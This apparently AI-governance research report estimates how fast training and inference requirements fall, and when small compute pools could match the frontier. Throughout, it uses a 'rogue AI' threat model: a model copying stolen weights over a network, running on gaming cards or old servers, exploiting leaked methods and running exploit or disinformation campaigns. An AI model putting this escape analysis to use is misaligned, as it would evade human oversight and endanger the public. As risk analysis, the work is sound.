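| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The compute-dependent changes hurt the smaller model and nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. This fits the theory, but they never beat the baseline, so the experiment doesn't show the large gains the theory predicts. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half of their combined saving when the model roughly doubled in size, so if anything they favour small developers. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only two model sizes and incomplete training runs. The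 MIT group also found no such decline in savings.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more practical case because developers already use them. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving over ordinary Transformers grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Sanderson and colleagues point out that these models also need a lot of memory and fast links between chips, because all the parameters must be stored even though few are used for any one token. A small pool of chips with slow links may therefore get little of the saving.

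The saving from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model has to succeed some of the time before training has anything to strengthen. Forethought reports that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones under this training, but knows of no clean measurement of how the saving varies with compute.

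### Better data

A developer can also reach a given capability with less compute by selecting better training data. Web pages contain advertising, duplicates and broken text, and training on these does little to improve the model. Developers now train separate classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model's performance.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han measured how much compute better datasets and model recipes saved. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better datasets reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. As in the MIT experiments, these savings overlap. They multiply to 44-fold, but moving from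 the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 pair saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature for a small developer. One H100 at 40 per cent of full speed could do a 10^19 FLOP run in seven hours, and anyone can download the datasets. The gains from filtering may also shrink for large models. Mediocre text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb it and still benefit from the useful part. Frontier developers also need so much text that, if they filtered strictly, they would have to repeat the remainder dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which claims that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

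Filtering has limits, however, because most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, which can only be filtered so many times. Some of the measured saving also reflects a change in what models are for, since newer models no longer learn some things that nobody tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, for example.

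The newest data are also harder to get. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Buying such data takes money and suppliers, so a rogue AI with stolen chips would have trouble doing it. It could still use data that others had released, or have another model write some, which would be cheaper than buying it.

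### Learning from a stronger model

Synthetic data are text that one model writes to train another. A stronger model might write textbook passages or worked solutions to problems. A program or a second model then removes the bad ones, and the new model trains on the rest. Microsoft's Phi series trained on a mixture of real text and synthetic textbook questions that GPT-3.5 wrote. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) reports that a Phi model matched or beat Google and Meta models that had about twice as many parameters.

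In the classic form of distillation, the new model, called the student, learns from the probabilities that the stronger one, the teacher, gives to every possible next word. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the student learns more from each example. If the teacher's owner sells only finished answers, the student must learn from those, which is less efficient but still avoids much of the trial and error.

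An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent as much compute. Savings of this size help explain why the compute requirement has fallen further than changes in architecture alone would account for.

The savings also depend on whether the teacher model's training is counted, and Ho notes that training-compute figures usually leave it out. Distillation saves training compute only for developers who don't have to train the teacher themselves. Training BERT and then DistilBERT would take 103 per cent of the compute needed for BERT alone.

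Ordinary distillation therefore cannot take the student beyond what its teachers make possible. Ho gives the example of a world where nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation would let developers match the best existing model with less compute, but spending the full 10^25 FLOP on a distilled model would not produce a better one. With a small pool of compute, distillation can produce models close to the frontier but not beyond it. If frontier developers stopped releasing or selling access to better models, the savings would run out once the student had learned what the available teachers could teach.

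Synthetic data can avoid this limit when a program can check the answers. A model that solves a mathematics problem once in a hundred tries can generate a hundred solutions and learn from the one that passes. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player by learning only from games against itself. But this approach replaces the teacher with more compute, because the model must also generate the failed attempts, and many useful tasks have no reliable checker.

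Distillation can keep improving models of a given size, because each new frontier model is a better teacher. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. The same mechanism should lower training requirements. Kembery describes a related "slipstream effect", in which larger frontier models reduce the compute that others need by helping to find more efficient methods.

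To do any of this, a small actor needs access to a teacher model. Open-weight models are available without conditions, and Epoch AI estimates that the best are only about four months behind closed models. Using a closed model as the teacher requires collecting a large number of its answers, which costs money, and the developer may notice and cut off access.

### Finding new methods

Research needs compute too, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and most don't. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined the experiments behind 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama models up to Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. Many needed little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in little more than a day. Testing a quarter of the innovations took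 almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and needed only short trials, though sometimes on many chips at once.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. Eight H100s fit in one server, so a small group could in principle have made a good part of this progress alone.

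This may overstate what such a group could do today. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and the typical hardware would be equivalent to about a thousand H100s. Barnett also counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed ideas, the earlier research behind successful ones, and most of the later work to confirm that they still helped in large models. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their compute use, and they would have designed smaller experiments under a cap.

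Confirming that a method works at scale may take more compute than any other part of developing it. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements which help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A researcher with eight chips could invent a method as important as the Transformer and be unable to tell. Forethought argues that, with enough compute, even a clumsy version of the Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. Large developers therefore need less insight to recognise a scale-dependent method.

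This matters less to a developer who will only ever do small runs, who needs methods that work at that scale and can test them directly. Frontier laboratories have little interest in methods whose benefits shrink in large models, so some useful ones may remain unexplored. Data selection is also promising, since a developer can train small models on different data mixtures and see which does best. Patel and Han credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could do much of this work.

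Most followers, though, do not need to repeat the search, because they can run the experiments that worked and skip the failures. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue came from a public paper, and DeepSeek itself had developed only five of the 17 he lists for DeepSeek-V3. Followers can also catch up when a laboratory does not publish its methods. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and competitors then work out the key ideas, rebuild them and use distillation to close the gap.

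Those competitors are companies with staff and data centres, and even they find the search hard. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. An actor with a thousandth of those competitors' resources would probably depend on what they and others release.

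Methods can leak before they are published. An unpublished method may fit in a few pages, and an employee who changes jobs can remember it. A rogue AI from a frontier laboratory might also know such methods, particularly if it had worked on the laboratory's own research. It would then start with the newest methods instead of waiting for them to become public, although some would be of little use without a large training run.

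### How far the fall can go

If the requirement kept falling tenfold a year, the compute needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 would fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^20 in six years. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, and a single H100 could supply it in two weeks. No known law rules this out, but it would be remarkable, and whether it is plausible depends on which past sources of savings can continue.

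Byrnes doubts that many of them can. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he says that progress in learning algorithms consists of the Transformer, the Chinchilla recipe and perhaps another tenfold improvement since 2018. Better data, distillation and methods that let a model handle longer documents add to this. Engineers have also made the same calculations run faster, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. These speedups are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

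As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In early 2026 it matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, for about $43,000. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is much slower than a tenfold fall each year. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and Byrnes thinks a modest list of improvements can account for the whole. The example shows that someone with one rented server can benefit from years of accumulated savings, at least for small models.

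All of this assumes that models will keep working roughly as they do now, which Byrnes doesn't expect. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a future design that learns more like the human brain could reach human-level intelligence with very little compute, and might run on one consumer chip. The brain becomes generally intelligent on about 20 watts and without reading trillions of words. Byrnes argues that if researchers found the principles behind how it learns, the compute requirement might drop by orders of magnitude in one step.

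How much computation the brain does is uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating it. One multiplies the number of connections between neurons by how often signals cross them and by the operations needed to imitate each crossing, which gives between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second. A high-end gaming card does a few times less, so Byrnes's claim is within the range of these estimates.

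Training a system like the brain takes more compute than running it. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 operations a second will have done about 10^24 by the age of 30. That is a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, but it would still take a thousand H100s a month at 40 per cent of full speed. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

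The fall need not stop at 10^24, which the trend above would cross in less than three years, because the brain is not a lower limit for language models. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match the brain, and a more efficient program might need less. The brain also has to be built from cells and run a body, while a language model can be dangerous with a much narrower set of skills. Computers already beat people at chess and arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's estimated operations.

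The brain also does not show that language models can approach its efficiency, because they may be the wrong kind of system. A person becomes fluent after fewer than a billion words, while a recent model is trained on more than ten trillion. Nobody knows how much of the difference comes from a better learning rule and how much from evolved structure already present at birth. A brain-like program would also need memory as well as operations. The brain has at least 10^14 connections, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. A consumer chip would be enough only if a program could do the same job with far less storage, which is possible but has not been demonstrated.

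Byrnes reads the history of language models as weak evidence that, once researchers have the right basic design, they soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. If so, a new design could need little compute to train soon after its discovery. The catch-up rates that researchers have measured so far describe improvements to language models and are almost no help in predicting when such a discovery might come.

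## What it takes to run a capable model on small hardware

A rogue AI that starts from published or stolen parameters can skip training, and the parameters can be copied like any other file. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over an hour. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and transfers in about two minutes.

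Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, mainly because training has to process trillions of tokens before the model is useful. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule, or about 300 years' work for one H100 at 40 per cent of full speed. Running the model takes 2N operations per token, or 64 billion, so the same H100 can do enough arithmetic for several thousand tokens a second.

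Training also needs more memory than running a model, because the software has to record how each parameter has been changing. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while running the model at 4 bits takes half a byte. The chips in a large training run must also keep exchanging results over fast links, whereas a small model can run on one chip.

### Memory

The parameters have to fit in the memory of the chip or chips that run the model:

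memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer bits. At 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values, though each small group of parameters shares a scaling factor that reduces the rounding error. The loss of quality is usually small at 4 bits and grows quickly below that.

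| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-of-the-line gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. It can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with 16 GB to spare, but not at 16 bits. The trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need sixteen of these cards, or one server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total.

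A stolen frontier model might be larger still. Most developers of closed models do not disclose their models' sizes, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated them from how many obscure facts each model could recall. The estimates suggest that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model in the study, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

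A running model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. For every token so far it stores some intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to compute them again:

memory for context = tokens of context × bytes per token × number of tasks at once

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this memory use for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. A context of 8,000 tokens takes 280 MB, or about 35 kB per token, so a long task of 128,000 tokens would take 4.5 GB. Kimi compresses the results it stores for each token, and models without this compression can need several times as much memory. The 16 GB left over on a gaming card therefore limits how long a task the model can work on, or how many tasks it can do at once.

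### Speed

To produce each token, the chip has to read from memory all the parameters that the token uses. When a model works on one task at a time, this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so that

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (parameters used per token × bytes per parameter)

An RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 TB from memory a second. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 16 GB, and the card must read all of it to generate each token, so it can generate at most about 110 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads. With a long context, the card must also read the stored results for earlier tokens, which lowers this limit.

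Real systems run more slowly than their rated bandwidth would allow. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to tests on large servers, the servers achieved about 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, though that figure includes delays in communication between chips, which a single card avoids. Speculative decoding recovers some of the speed. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations increase speed about threefold.

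Mixture-of-experts models make a larger difference on slow hardware, because the chip reads only the active parameters for each token. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 32 billion per token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each, and runs from the ordinary memory of an old server that reads 200 GB a second. It can generate at most about 12 tokens a second. If it used all its parameters for every token, the limit would be 0.4.

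Someone without a large enough machine could split the model across several, but every token would have to pass through each of them in turn. With 15 links and a delay of 30 milliseconds on each, the delays alone would add 0.45 seconds per token, limiting the model to about two tokens a second on any one task, however fast the chips are. The machines could work on other tasks while they wait, so total output would fall by less than the speed of each task.

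Arithmetic limits how fast a model reads input, because it can process all of the input at once. The speed in tokens per second is at most the chip's operations per second divided by twice the number of parameters. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second in practice could process about 1,600 input tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model, so a 25,000-token document would take about 16 seconds.

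### What a gaming card can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored on its release in December 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent and o1 scored 75. But GPT-5, released a week after the Qwen model, scored 69 on the index.

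Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, provides some independent support. It found that open models of all sizes trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Quality may also be slightly lower than published scores suggest, because those scores usually come from the full-precision model, and a 32-billion-parameter model has to be quantized to fit on the card.

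The comparison is now old, and Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, showed no update in November 2026. The four-month lag that Epoch AI gives for open-weight models doesn't apply to small hardware, because the best of them are far too large for a gaming card. Neoteric's blog post *Local AI inflection point* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 per cent in April 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released six days earlier, scored 87.6 per cent. At 4 bits the Alibaba model takes up less than 14 GB. A blog post about a public benchmark is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that small models have fallen further behind.

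The gap between frontier models and local ones may already be small for simple questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared frontier models with local models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. On questions that need no follow-up, the local models' answers were at least as good as the frontier models' 71 per cent of the time in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 2023. However, such questions are the easiest conditions for a small model, and a rogue AI would need a model that could carry out long tasks.

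### Capability per parameter

Why do small models keep getting better? Part of the answer is that developers get more capability out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure this with what they call capability density:

density = N_ref / N

A model's density is N_ref/N, where N is its number of parameters and N_ref is the number that a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. To find N_ref, researchers trained six sizes of small model in the same way and fitted a curve for how the loss on test answers falls with size. They then used larger open-weight models to work out what score goes with a given loss.

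Among 29 open-weight models, the highest density (capability per parameter) doubled every 3.3 months. In February 2024, for instance, a 2.4-billion-parameter model matched a 7-billion-parameter model from four months earlier. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold a year. If that rate continued, a capability that needs a trillion parameters today would need 32 billion in about a year and a half.

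In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) got a similar figure from much more data. Puri took the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six public tests and compared the sizes of those whose average score passed a given threshold. The size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri used the 25th percentile of size rather than the smallest model, so one unusual result could not set the trend. The newest Llama models in the data date from December 2024, so the year probably ended in early 2025.

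Both trends are based on public benchmarks, and Puri admits that developers may have tuned their models to pass them. Another problem with the densing law is that its reference model is assumed to have trained on one trillion tokens, while real small models now train on many times more. According to Epoch AI's list of work on open-weight models, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommended. Developers are spending extra training compute to make models that need less compute to run, and anyone who downloads such a model benefits without having to supply the extra training compute.

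A rogue AI could not count on shrinking itself in the same way. Xiao and colleagues found that compressing a finished model, by cutting out parameters or by distilling it, usually made it less dense. Their evidence is from 2024, and methods have improved since. Even so, a trillion-parameter AI trying to move to a gaming card would probably do better to use a small model that someone else had trained well. That would be a different model, perhaps with different aims.

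Small models are not getting better at recalling obscure facts. Li's test consists of 1,400 questions on facts that a model cannot work out, such as when a minor museum opened or what field a little-cited researcher works in. If the densing law held for this kind of knowledge, scores at a given size should have risen by 0.0129 a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than the number of parameters used for each token. Li cites estimates that a model can store only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would explain the result.

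A small model may therefore reason as well as a much larger one while knowing far less. It is unclear how much this would hinder a rogue AI. The AI could keep a library of documents on disk, which is far cheaper than chip memory, or look things up online. But it would have to realise what it didn't know, and searching takes time and may leave traces.

### The price of a finished task

The compute needed to run a model depends on how many tokens it processes as well as how many parameters it has. Reasoning models generate many tokens, and an agent may take hundreds of actions and read the result of each. If a small model needs ten times as many tokens as a large one for the same task, the extra tokens can cancel out the compute saved by its smaller size.

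Prices reflect both effects. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each of about a hundred models on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest market price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only the models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, and estimated how fast the price of a fixed score fell. They repeated this for open-weight models alone, because any company can host these and competition should keep the price near the cost of the hardware. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware prices. The table gives the yearly fall, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

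| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The paper summarises this as a five- to tenfold fall each year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. The threefold figure may be slightly low. The paper treats a 30 per cent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar as a 30 per cent fall in cost, which is a larger change. Correcting this would give about 3.5.

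The last column is the most useful for someone with a fixed stock of hardware, because it comes closest to measuring how much more work the same chips can do each year. Its estimate is well below the densing law's elevenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that the estimate is much lower than other measures of efficiency, but treats running costs as the ideal measure and gives this estimate half the weight in its average. One likely reason for the difference is that newer models use fewer parameters but produce more text. The estimate also depends on selecting the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only about 1.2-fold a year after the hardware adjustment was left out, and the interval includes no fall.

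The price fell much faster for harder work, by a factor of 31 a year among models in the highest band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. So the price of a capability may fall quickly in the first year or two after it appears and more slowly after that.

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and produced more text. Among models below a fixed cost, progress on GPQA levelled off, although progress in mathematics and software hardly slowed. Someone on a fixed budget would therefore have kept up with only some of the frontier's progress.

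### The dispute over inference costs

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord thinks these rising costs are a lasting burden. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs each time they want the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over many users but has to pay for inference on each use.

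Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer outputs. In OpenAI's published charts for o1, using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

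Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a rapid increase in the compute used to run models would somewhat lower the importance of open weights. If he is right, a copy of a model's parameters is worth less than it used to be, because a rogue AI might have a frontier model's parameters but lack the chips to let the model think for long enough.

Epoch AI agrees that the first users of a new capability pay a lot, but disputes that the cost stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, though in only eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year overall, the same range as in *The Price of Progress*. It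 also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the graphs' horizontal axes and better training methods can steepen the curve.

Epoch AI seems right that the compute needed for any fixed capability falls rapidly, since two separate approaches both show this. But part of that fall helps little on small hardware. If GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens because it was a larger model that did more with each one, it would need more memory, and someone with a gaming card couldn't run it. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers distil them, and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

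A second dispute is about the cost of AI agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that the well-known charts of AI time horizons omit the cost of the work, and finds moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work is rising exponentially at the frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the AI's cost, as a share of what a person would cost for the same task, had not risen from one frontier model to the next. When it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

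Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model might use more compute. It may be using more on the same task, or it may be doing a larger task with the same compute per unit of work. An employer would worry mainly about the first, since a month's work is worth more than an hour's. Both limit a rogue AI with one gaming card, because the card can produce a limited number of tokens a day and a month's work takes more tokens than an hour's at any given efficiency.

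### One slow copy or thousands

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, notes that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, a gaming card produces 360,000 tokens an hour. A model that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 would therefore do between 20 minutes and three and a half hours of human work for each hour it ran. The old server with the trillion-parameter model, at 12 tokens a second, would do between one and eleven hours of human work a day. Slow hardware can therefore run one AI at roughly the pace of one person, if the model can do the work at all.

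One such copy could do real damage. Puri estimated how much compute a range of historical campaigns, including disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning fraud, would have needed if run with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, data-centre chips now several generations old, would have been enough for any of them. Such a system cost thousands of dollars second-hand. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough to run these campaigns.

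Running many copies is much cheaper per copy, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every task in progress. The time for each step, in which every task gets one more token, is roughly

(size of parameters + number of tasks × context memory per task) / memory bandwidth

until there are so many tasks that arithmetic becomes the limit. Take the gaming card again, with 16 GB of parameters, and suppose each task needs 1 GB for its context. With 16 tasks at once the card has to read 32 GB per step where it used to read 17, so each task runs at about half speed but total output rises more than eightfold.

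Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 uses a data-centre rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together read 576 TB a second. Reading all 500 GB of parameters takes under a millisecond, and each additional task adds about a two-thousandth of that time. The rack can work on hundreds of tasks at once before arithmetic slows it down. Allowing for real-world losses, Epoch AI estimates the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens a second, as much as 32,000 of the old servers produce.

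That figure is for short tasks. With the 128,000-token contexts typical of long agent tasks, Epoch AI's estimate of total output is about 40 times lower, so the rack would produce about 10,000 tokens a second. Based on the GPT-5 figures, it would still do the daily work of 100 to 1,000 people. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had enough hardware for about 7 million such "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

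The number of copies matters most for work that can be split into many separate pieces. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A rogue AI with a small pool of chips could produce a few such exploits. An organisation checking every widely used program for similar flaws would need thousands of copies working in parallel, because one slow copy would still be checking the first programs when new versions came out.

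## When compute outside control could match today's frontier

A small pool of chips would take longer to reach today's best capabilities if it had to train a model than if it only had to run one. Training is also the route for which researchers have measured the catch-up rate.

### The crossing time

Let C be the training compute that today's frontier requires, P the compute that a pool can supply in one training run, g the catch-up rate and r the factor by which the pool grows each year. After t years, the requirement has fallen to C / g^t and the pool can supply P × r^t. These are equal when

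C / P = (g × r)^t

and taking logarithms gives the crossing time in years:

t = ln(C / P) / (ln g + ln r)

If the pool doesn't grow, r is 1 and ln r is zero, so the formula reduces to the one in the first section. Otherwise, g and r affect the crossing time only through their product. If each year the pool doubles and the requirement falls tenfold, they cross at the same time as they would if the pool stayed fixed and the requirement fell 20-fold a year.

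The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so take that as C. One H100-equivalent working at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A thousand of them supply 3.5 × 10^24, which is 145 times too little. At a tenfold yearly fall, a pool of that size would wait

t = ln(145) / ln(10) = 2.2 years.

The table gives the crossing time in years for four pools of compute that never grow. It assumes that a gaming card performs 10^14 operations a second in practice.

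| Pool | FLOP in 100 days | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 5.5 × 10^22 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| One gaming card | 8.6 × 10^20 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

These are the dates when a pool could start its run, and the model would be ready 100 days later. A longer run wouldn't help much. With 1,000 chips and a tenfold fall, a year-long run could start about seven months earlier but would finish two months later, because a run that starts later can use better methods.

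### What the answer depends on

The crossing time depends most on the catch-up rate, g. Raising g from 3 to 60 divides every crossing time by 3.7, which shortens the 16-chip pool's by six years. Ho's 80 per cent interval for the catch-up rate, twofold to 50-fold, would put the crossing for 1,000 chips between 1.3 and 7.2 years away. Errors in C and P matter less because the crossing time depends on their logarithms. A tenfold error in either shifts the crossing time by one year if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, and by 2.1 years if they fall threefold.

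C could easily be wrong by that much. Grok 4 is a poor benchmark for efficiency because it used more compute without being clearly better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Setting C to 10^26 FLOP makes the crossing come 0.7 years sooner if compute requirements fall tenfold a year.

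A larger error probably runs in the opposite direction, making the table's times too short. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers have since released much better models without disclosing how much compute they used. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run in November 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Using that figure for C, and assuming requirements fall tenfold a year, 1,000 chips would need 3.1 years instead of 2.2, and 16 chips would need 4.9 instead of 4.0. The table therefore describes the frontier of mid-2025, and matching today's would take perhaps a year longer.

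The growth of the pool matters more when the catch-up rate is low. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, so someone who spends the same amount on new chips each time gets more compute every year. If the pool grew at that rate (r = 1.49), the wait for 1,000 chips would fall from 2.2 to 1.8 years at a tenfold catch-up rate, and from 4.5 to 3.3 years at a threefold rate. If the pool grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, the waits would be 1.5 and 2.4 years. If failed chips could not be replaced, the pool would shrink and r would be less than 1.

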